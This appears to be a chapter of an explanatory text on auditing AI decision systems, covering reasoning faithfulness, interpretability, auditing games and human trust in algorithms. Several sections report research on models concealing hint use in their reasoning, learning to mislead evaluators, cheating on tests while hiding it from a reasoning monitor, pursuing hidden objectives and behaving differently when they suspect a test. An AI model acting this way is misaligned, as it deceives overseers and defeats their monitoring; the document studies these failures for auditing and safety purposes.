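The dispute over OpenAI's Yang–Mills result is about which statement was proved. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Proving this is part of a famous prize problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code proves a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless a proof also establishes further properties. If the post is right, the announcement is misleading even if every line of the code is valid.

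### Why a loan decision has no certificate

A certificate needs a test that depends only on the question and the answer. Nobody has such a test for whether the bank should have lent to a particular applicant. Repayment can't serve as the test, because refused applicants never get a loan to repay, and a loan that ends in default may still have been reasonable given what the bank knew. People also disagree about what fairness requires, and computation can't settle that disagreement.

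A medical plan has similar problems. A doctor can check that each dose is within the safe range and that no two drugs interact dangerously. But the patient follows only one plan, so nobody sees how they would have done on another.

Certificates are worth having for the parts of these answers that allow them. The bank's program could attach to each decision the policy rule it applied and the figures it used, and a simple program could confirm that the figures satisfy the rule. That would catch arithmetic mistakes and breaches of the policy. People would still have to judge whether the policy expresses what the bank wants, which is much like reviewing a statement in Lean. For anything the certificate leaves out, the auditor may want to ask the system for its reasons.

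### Reasons that are faithful and reasons that are legible

Many systems now explain their answers or work through a problem in text before answering. This stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and legible if a person can follow it.

An explanation can be easy to follow without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose the bank's program rejects someone because of an old address, and a language model attached to it writes "debt too high relative to income". Any applicant can follow this explanation, but it's unfaithful. Researchers have also found a language model adding two numbers by one method and then describing another. A printout of every multiplication the network performed would be faithful, but no one could follow it. Code can have the same problem, as the packing rule c14 did.

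An explanation can be true but unfaithful, giving a sound reason for a decision that was made for a different one. High debt may well be a good reason to reject an applicant, but if the applicant's street tipped the decision, the street is likely to matter for the next applicant who lives there. In mathematics the difference often does little harm, since a valid proof establishes a theorem even if the system reached it another way. But an auditor who relies on stated reasons to predict untested decisions needs them to be faithful.

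Some systems produce their explanations in a separate step. *ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) first evolves a program purely for its score, with no requirement that anyone understand it. It then runs experiments on the finished program, searches the literature and writes a research paper about why the program works. Zhao and colleagues separated the two phases because the best-performing program may not be the easiest to explain. The system checks that every work cited in the generated paper exists in its database, and they report no fabricated citations. The explanation can still be wrong even if the citations are real, so a reader should treat the generated paper as a hypothesis about the program and give most weight to its experiments.

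### Hints that models used without saying so

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows in full what produced a model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this by introducing one of the causes themselves. They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, the answer placed in the question's metadata, and a statement that the user had obtained the answer through unauthorised access.

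If a model chose B without the hint and switched to the hinted answer C when it was there, the hint probably caused the switch. The measure is then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning mentions using the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

with a correction for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 percent on average and DeepSeek R1 scored 39 percent. In most cases, therefore, someone who read the reasoning would not have learned why the model changed its answer. Nor did unfaithful reasoning look hasty, since it was longer on average than faithful reasoning.

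Chen and colleagues also trained a model in environments that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. It learned to choose that answer more than 99 percent of the time. In five of the six environments, the hint appeared in its reasoning in fewer than 2 percent of cases. An auditor who read thousands of these explanations could easily have missed that the model was exploiting its evaluator.

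These hints were very easy to use, and a model can copy an answer without thinking about it in words. METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints that took several steps to decode, and found that the models nearly always showed their work. This fits the idea that a model's written reasoning is most informative when the task is too hard to do without it. The result is less reassuring about a bias that takes no effort to apply, such as marking down an applicant because of their first name.

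For that reason, later researchers often study whether the reasoning is monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to detect a particular behaviour even if it leaves out much else. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) that reading the reasoning usually caught much more than watching actions and answers alone, and that longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor. They saw no large decline in monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. In 2026, however, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable. An auditor can't assume that a result about one model's reasoning, or a spot test result, also holds for the model's successor.

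The bank's auditor can run a version of the hint experiment. If the stated reason for a rejection is high debt, the auditor lowers the debt and checks whether the program approves. The auditor then restores the debt and changes the old address, which the explanation doesn't mention. If the program then approves, the explanation left out something that mattered. Passing this test shows only that the explanation was right about these two features for this applicant.

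### Training that makes answers harder to check

How easy an answer is to check depends partly on what the evaluator rewarded. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only to reach the right answer, its solutions became more accurate but harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from the model before this training.

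Their remedy used a second, much weaker model as a verifier:

1. Train the verifier to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train the stronger model in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and repeat.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from approving solutions that merely look good. Although no person took part in the training, people also got better over the rounds at judging the helpful solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky ones. However, the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded correctness alone.

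Rewarding approval without such a safeguard can make a model's errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers rated highly by people or by a stand-in trained to judge as people do. They tested the model on programming problems and on questions about long passages, and gave evaluators between three and ten minutes per answer. After the training, evaluators approved more answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on programming.

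Although nobody had asked it to mislead, the model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. As with GenProg's empty list, the search had produced output that the evaluator would accept even though it was wrong.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and later work has extended them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks while another model read its reasoning and penalised any sign of an intention to cheat. This reduced cheating at first, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it. The researchers recommended against penalising a model's reasoning in this way, since doing so could remove the evidence that reveals cheating.

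DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, is closer to Kirchner's approach. Its developers trained a verifier to look for gaps in written proofs and rewarded the prover for proofs that passed. Another check penalised the verifier for reporting faults that didn't exist. The model reached gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But its verifier was a strong model, and a proof that passes such a verifier may still be hard for a person to follow.

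Some of OpenAI's October manuscripts were very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Infobae reports that another expert called some of the texts "AI rubbish", while a third thought the papers he had looked at cited other authors better. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished articles. These anecdotes can't show whether training made the writing worse, because nobody has compared the manuscripts with the same model's writing at an earlier stage of training.

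The bank's auditor should find out whether the program's explanations ever affected its score and, if so, who judged them. If loan officers rated the explanations during training and the bank kept the versions they liked, the search selected for explanations that convince loan officers. The auditor should then expect convincing explanations even for unsound decisions.

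## Look inside a learned network

If loan officers' approval shaped the explanations the bank's system gives, the auditor may prefer to ignore those explanations and look at the network. With white-box access, the auditor can record the number that each unit outputs as the network calculates a decision. The obvious plan is to find out what each unit responds to, label it, and read the reasons for a decision from the labels.

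### Three features in two units

This plan sometimes works. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mention units in image networks that respond to curves and apparently nothing else. But many units respond to several unrelated things, and units with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. They explain this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether an applicant has several employers.

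Suppose two units in the bank's network have to keep track of three features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show how this can work if each feature gets its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Several employers | 1 | 0 |
| Recent move | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recent inheritance | −0.5 | −0.87 |

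Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 responds to two, so neither can have a simple label. The next layer can still recover the features. For each one, it multiplies the two units' values by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If an applicant has recently moved and has neither of the other features, the units hold −0.5 and 0.87. The totals are −0.5 for several employers, 1 for a recent move and −0.5 for an inheritance. Replacing the negative totals with zero gives 0, 1 and 0, which exactly matches the applicant's features.

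The encoding goes wrong when features occur together. For an applicant with several employers and a recent move, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and both features register at half strength in the next layer. If all three features are present, they cancel out and both units hold 0, as they would for an applicant with none of them, so no later calculation on these two units can distinguish those applicants.

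Whether this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three occurs independently in 1 percent of applicants, about 3 applicants in 10,000 have two or more, and one in a million has all three. The network would lose very little accuracy by storing the features this way, and 300 random test applications would probably not include a single affected applicant.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They caution that it's very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

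Units can be hard to label even without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in two units along directions that are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the units, so both units respond to both features. This loses no information, and rotating the directions back would give each feature its own unit. Researchers therefore often look for directions instead of labelling units. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the original network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. People or language models then label each direction from the inputs that activate it.

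### Addition on a clock

Modular addition is a task that people understand completely, so it can help show what a full explanation of a network might look like. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those pairs first. Only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it also get nearly all the other pairs right. They then worked out from its weights and activity how it did this:

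1. It places each number $n$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wn, \sin wn)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ determines how many times the 113 numbers go around the circle.
2. It combines the points for $a$ and $b$ to get the point for $a+b$.
3. It scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. It does this for several values of $k$, adds up the scores and picks the highest.

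The second step uses two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(u+v)=\cos u\cos v-\sin u\sin v$$
$$\sin(u+v)=\sin u\cos v+\cos u\sin v$$

On an ordinary clock, with angles measured from 12, the number 10 is at 300 degrees, so its cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, so its cosine and sine are 0 and 1. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

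On any one circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, just below the right answer's score of 1. The network mainly used five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer that scores well on one circle tends to score badly on others, so the right answer has a clearly higher total when the scores are added.

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by interfering with the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 percent of frequencies slightly improved it. These results are much stronger evidence than activity that looks periodic, because the explanation predicted both of them.

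### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some use a different method. The method above, which they call the Clock, has to multiply values from one number by values from the other. A standard network of this type can multiply them with its attention mechanism, which lets one part of the input control how much another part counts. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with that control fixed, so it couldn't easily multiply.

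They found that this network averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is at 195 degrees, directly across the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line. The regions around these lines look like slices, which gave the Pizza method its name.

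The two methods produce these scores for an answer $c$ on a single circle:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$
$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks as $a$ and $b$ move apart on the circle, and it is zero when they are opposite. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but they all have their midpoint at the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult.

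Zhong and colleagues could therefore distinguish the methods by checking whether the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. That network got only 32.8 percent of pairs right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. The standard network got every pair right with three.

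An auditor who saw only the complete networks' final answers would not have noticed any of this. The auditor could have found the difference from the raw scores alone, but would have needed a reason to sort them by distance.

Later researchers dispute how different the two networks are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and analyzed all the units sharing a frequency as one group. In both networks, the first layer after attention held the disc of added points that supposedly belongs to the Pizza. They argue that the Clock doesn't arise naturally and that both networks use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes one abstract method behind both, despite low-level differences.

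Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in the networks' scores, so part of the disagreement is about how different two procedures must be to count as different algorithms. But it should worry auditors that researchers were still arguing about such small networks and such a simple task nearly three years after the first explanation.

### Same answers, different reasons

There is now better evidence that identical answers can come from different processes. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones was odd or even. All 30 were 100 percent accurate. The researchers then tried every set of internal units to find the smallest one that carried the running answer. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

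They also built two networks whose outputs, at a fixed delay after the input, have exactly the same probabilities. Testing only the output at that delay cannot tell the networks apart, no matter how many tests are run. If one internal unit is also recorded, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network.

If two programs give the same answer to every possible input, their different methods can't affect any decision. With addition modulo 59, an auditor could test all 3,481 pairs and ignore the method. But nobody can test every possible loan application. Suppose one lending program relies on applicants' debts and another on their old addresses, and the two give the same answers on all 300 test cases because people from poor areas happened to have more debt that year. An auditor can't tell from those results which program the bank has, but the programs will start to give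 different answers when people with little debt apply from those areas.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar kind of inspection to a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they identified features in the model and traced how these influenced one another as the model produced an answer. One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59.

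The model computed this sum along two paths at once. One path estimated the answer, and the other computed its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 is in that range and ends in 5. The second path is modular addition, since the last digit of a sum is the sum modulo 10.

When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens. It had presumably learned this description from texts that explain addition, and training had never required the description to match the calculation.

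Although the answer is right either way, the mismatch could mislead an auditor about where to look for mistakes. An auditor who believed the description would check sums that involve carrying. But the two paths seem more likely to fail when the rough estimate is off, which could also happen in a long sum with nothing to carry.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Claude's method of addition was unexpected but easy to understand once someone found it. A machine might also rely on ideas that no person has had. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, so its ideas didn't have to come from human games.

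*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero's network and find positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied such positions and got better at solving them. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't have, and that people can learn some of it.

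This is some evidence that people can come to understand unfamiliar machine reasoning, although four players are a very small group. The players may also have become better at finding AlphaZero's moves without being able to explain them. An auditor needs something closer to an explanation, and usually can't call on the best people in the world at the task.

### Looking for something planted

None of this shows that inspection helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Researchers test whether it does with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it.

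In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They gave four teams different levels of access and asked them to find out what was wrong. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model from outside, did not. This suggests that access matters a lot, but the successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. With so few teams, differences in skill could also have affected the outcome.

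People can also play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end the investigator made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

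| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work entirely from outside the network. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing, tools that look inside raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, while the best outside tool raised it to 86.6 percent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the inside tools slightly lowered the success rate on average.

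Tools that look inside a model sometimes revealed useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. In a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. So the success rates partly measure how well one fairly small language model used the tools. A more capable investigator, or a person, might use them better.

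The planted behaviours may also be easier to find from outside than some real flaws. In *Pando* (2026), another benchmark of this kind, asking the model worked at least as well as every inside method when the model explained itself faithfully. When explanations were missing or misleading, looking inside could help, though most inside methods still failed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern in models with planted medical biases. The more often a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias, the better an auditor did with outside tools alone (correlation 0.79).

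This is fairly encouraging for the bank's auditor, since a network that produces no reasoning of its own is the kind of case where inspection should add most. In Pando, the methods that helped were mainly gradient-based. They calculate how much a model's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For the bank's network this is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial\,\text{input}_i}$$

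for each input $i$, which a computer can calculate for all the inputs at once. A large value for the old address would be a good reason to investigate further, although it describes only small changes around one application.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that developed gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

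### Words that a model might say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a tool that may suit auditors better, because its output is a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Language models process text in layers. For each layer, the J-lens estimates how a small change in that layer's activity would affect what the model says, now or later in the text:

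$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity of layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity of the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. Those with the highest scores are the ones the activity would tend to make the model output, whether or not it outputs them this time.

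Gurnee and colleagues report that the word "trick" appeared in this way in a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit its evaluator's biases. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared during some safety tests. When the researchers removed the activity behind these words, previously hidden harmful tendencies sometimes emerged.

This gives evaluators a new way to check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, even if the model doesn't write its suspicion down. But any change to a network's activity can also produce behaviour that the unaltered network would not show. In AuditBench, for example, adding activity meant to make models more honest led to false confessions. The evaluator should therefore check whether a more realistic version of the test produces the same behaviour.

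Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Most of a model's features lie outside the part it reads. According to the paper, when the researchers suppress that part, a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences. So if a model automatically marks down applicants with certain names, the J-lens may show nothing. The bank's own network doesn't produce words, so the auditor couldn't use the J-lens on it.

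### Partial views and wrong explanations

Every tool described here gives an incomplete view. Anthropic acknowledges that its method for tracing Claude's features reveals only part of what happens inside the model. A study by He and colleagues shows that even a small gap can make a measurement almost worthless. It examined a measure of how strongly the parts of a network work together. With one of four units unrecorded, any valid 95 percent range for that measure had to cover, on average, at least 84 percent of the possible values, and more recordings of the same type didn't help.

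An auditor who understands only a small part of the network can still prove that something is wrong, for example by finding that the old address changes decisions. A partial search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, as with searches for failures from outside.

A more serious problem is that an explanation can fit the evidence and still be wrong. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which the directions in some sparse autoencoders stayed close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a good score doesn't show that the network uses the directions an autoencoder finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a method for finding the parts responsible for a behaviour returned different sets of parts when the inputs varied, although the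 sets were interchangeable in function. An auditor who saw only one set might wrongly conclude that the other parts were irrelevant.

Researchers can reduce this risk by using the explanation to predict something new, then intervening in the network to check the prediction. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature in six levels. At the lowest level, the network's activity merely contains some information about the feature. An explanation reaches the highest level if it correctly predicts what will happen inside the network and in its behaviour under changes that weren't used to produce the explanation. Many audit findings are worded as if they were at the highest level but have evidence only for the lowest. For example, even if a classifier can tell from the network's activity that an applicant comes from a poor area, the network may not use that information.

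### What an inspection costs

Nanda and colleagues' network had roughly 200,000 weights, judging by its dimensions, and did one thing. The bank's network has 50 times as many, and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion. Even finding the parts involved in a single behaviour can take a lot of computation. A study by He and colleagues examined how a small language model identifies which person a sentence refers to. They tried all 16,384 combinations of 14 components on 2,048 pairs of prompts, about 33.6 million trials in total. The model has 144 such components, so trying every combination would be impossible.

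They then showed that testing one specific claim can be far cheaper. Their basic tool is an interchange. They run the network on one input, copy the activity of a few chosen components into its run on another input, and check whether the answer changes as it should if those components carry the relevant information. To establish a claim with an error risk of at most $\alpha$, the average number of trials has to be at least

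$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $D^*$ measures how much information each trial gives, under the best design, to separate the real network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the top of the fraction is about 3, the same 3 as in the $3/n$ rule for spot tests. If each trial gives 0.01 units of information, the auditor needs at least 300. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough.

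Borderline claims take far more trials to establish. Suppose the claim is that a set of components determines the answer in more than 90 percent of trials. If the true rate is half as far from 90 percent, establishing the claim takes about four times as many trials.

He and colleagues registered 223 claims about components of seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and predicted how much testing each claim would need. They established 220 of the claims, mostly within the predicted range. The claims were modest because they identified only which few components carry a piece of information, with little about how the model calculates it or what else it does.

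Suppose the bank's auditor wants to know whether the network penalises people from poor areas. The simplest test is to change the address on an application, but the network may combine the applicant's college, employer and phone company into an internal estimate of where they come from, and reach the same decision without the address. If the auditor can find the units that carry this estimate, they can copy in the activity from an applicant with similar finances who grew up in a richer area. If rejections often turn into approvals, the auditor has good evidence that the network uses where people come from. If nothing changes, other units may carry the same information, so the auditor would have to repeat the test with more units before ruling this out.

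## Decide how far to rely on the system

The bank's auditor now has incomplete results from reading, testing and inspecting the program. The bank has to decide which loans, if any, the program may approve or reject on its own. Staff trust in the program is a poor guide, because in experiments people often trust or distrust a system for reasons that have little to do with how often it is right.

### Trust before and after people see mistakes

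In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues found that a recommender system predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends or relatives did. According to Valley News (2016), participants saw their partner's ratings of four jokes and predicted the ratings of eight others. The system, based on 454 people's ratings, had the same task. One set of 75 pairs included spouses and close friends, as *It's No Joke* describes. People were still reluctant to rely on the system, partly because they thought human recommendations were easier to understand.

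People may also abandon a program after watching it work. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast how well business students had done, based on their application files, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Before choosing, some saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither.

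In the first study, with 361 participants, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and people's own forecasts $1.38. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't seen them. Seeing their own mistakes barely changed participants' confidence in themselves. Across all five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of results had seen the model outperform the human.

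Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since even the model came within five percentiles of the right answer less than a fifth of the time. People who saw only the model's results couldn't compare them with their own, but many of those who saw both still chose the worse forecaster.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people who have no record to look at tend to prefer algorithms. They measured how far people move towards advice:

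$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would move to 174 with the algorithm label and 177 with the other.

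The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies also preferred the model, or were indifferent, before they saw its mistakes. When Logg's team reused one of those forecasting tasks without showing any results, 88 percent chose the model over another participant and 66 percent chose it over themselves. *In Praise of Computation* covered a variety of settings, and its respondents were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm.

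People who prefer algorithms can still give their advice too little weight. In another of Logg's experiments, the algorithm averaged 314 people's estimates, and participants should have given it nearly all the weight but gave it about a third. A group of 70 national security professionals discounted advice from every source, and their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm. The bank's loan officers may also discount the system's advice.

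### When people think they understand

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked about 400 people how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending. Half of them had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding from 1 to 7.

| | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
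| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |

Trying to explain the judge's reasoning made people realise how little they knew about it. Bonezzi and colleagues found similar patterns for recruiters and radiologists, although people still felt they understood the recruiter noticeably better than the algorithm after trying to explain both. They argue that people imagine how they would decide and assume that a judge decides in much the same way. When they told participants that ordinary people find such assessments hard, the illusion of understanding the judge shrank, while the illusion about the algorithm hardly changed. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, report that a similar illusion about doctors contributes to people's reluctance to use medical AI.

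These experiments measured the feeling of understanding, which can change without anyone learning anything. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A button marked "See how we decided" might therefore make the bank's customers more trusting even if nobody clicks it.

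### A clear model whose mistakes were harder to catch

Real transparency can also have unwanted effects. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and, in the two-input version, $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions predicted nearly identical prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

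People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. In the first experiment they said they were more confident in the model, but their estimates didn't reflect this, and the difference in confidence didn't recur in the second experiment.

To test whether people would catch mistakes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds over a million dollars for the bathrooms alone, but few buyers would pay that much for extra bathrooms in such a small home. People who could see the formula corrected its prediction less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that all the numbers in the formula distracted those who saw it from the odd layout.

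Two further experiments support this, though not conclusively. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, the original effect returned, except when a message in red warned that the apartment was unusual. The bank could ask loan officers to decide before they see the program's answer, and it could flag unusual applications.

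### Explanations from language models

In Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in answers but no better at telling which were right. People were better at judging the answers when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's confidence.

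In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether readers can follow the reasoning text that many systems now display. They altered steps in these texts to find out which ones influenced later steps, then asked people to identify them. People were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So even if the bank's system showed everything it wrote, a loan officer might well misjudge which parts mattered.

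These studies show why it's important to separate trust that rises from trust that tracks reliability. Suppose a system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and adding explanations changes what people do with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people follow | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong answers that people follow | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

People have become worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, even though a survey would show that trust had gone up. The gap between how often they follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 20. The explanations may still be worth having if mistakes do little damage, but they do harm overall if the loss from following a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times the gain from following a right one.

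Seeing a system fail can make people more cautious, as it did with the diagram tool that Anthis and colleagues tested. But lower average bids don't show whether people learned which tasks not to give it.

### When a good record is enough

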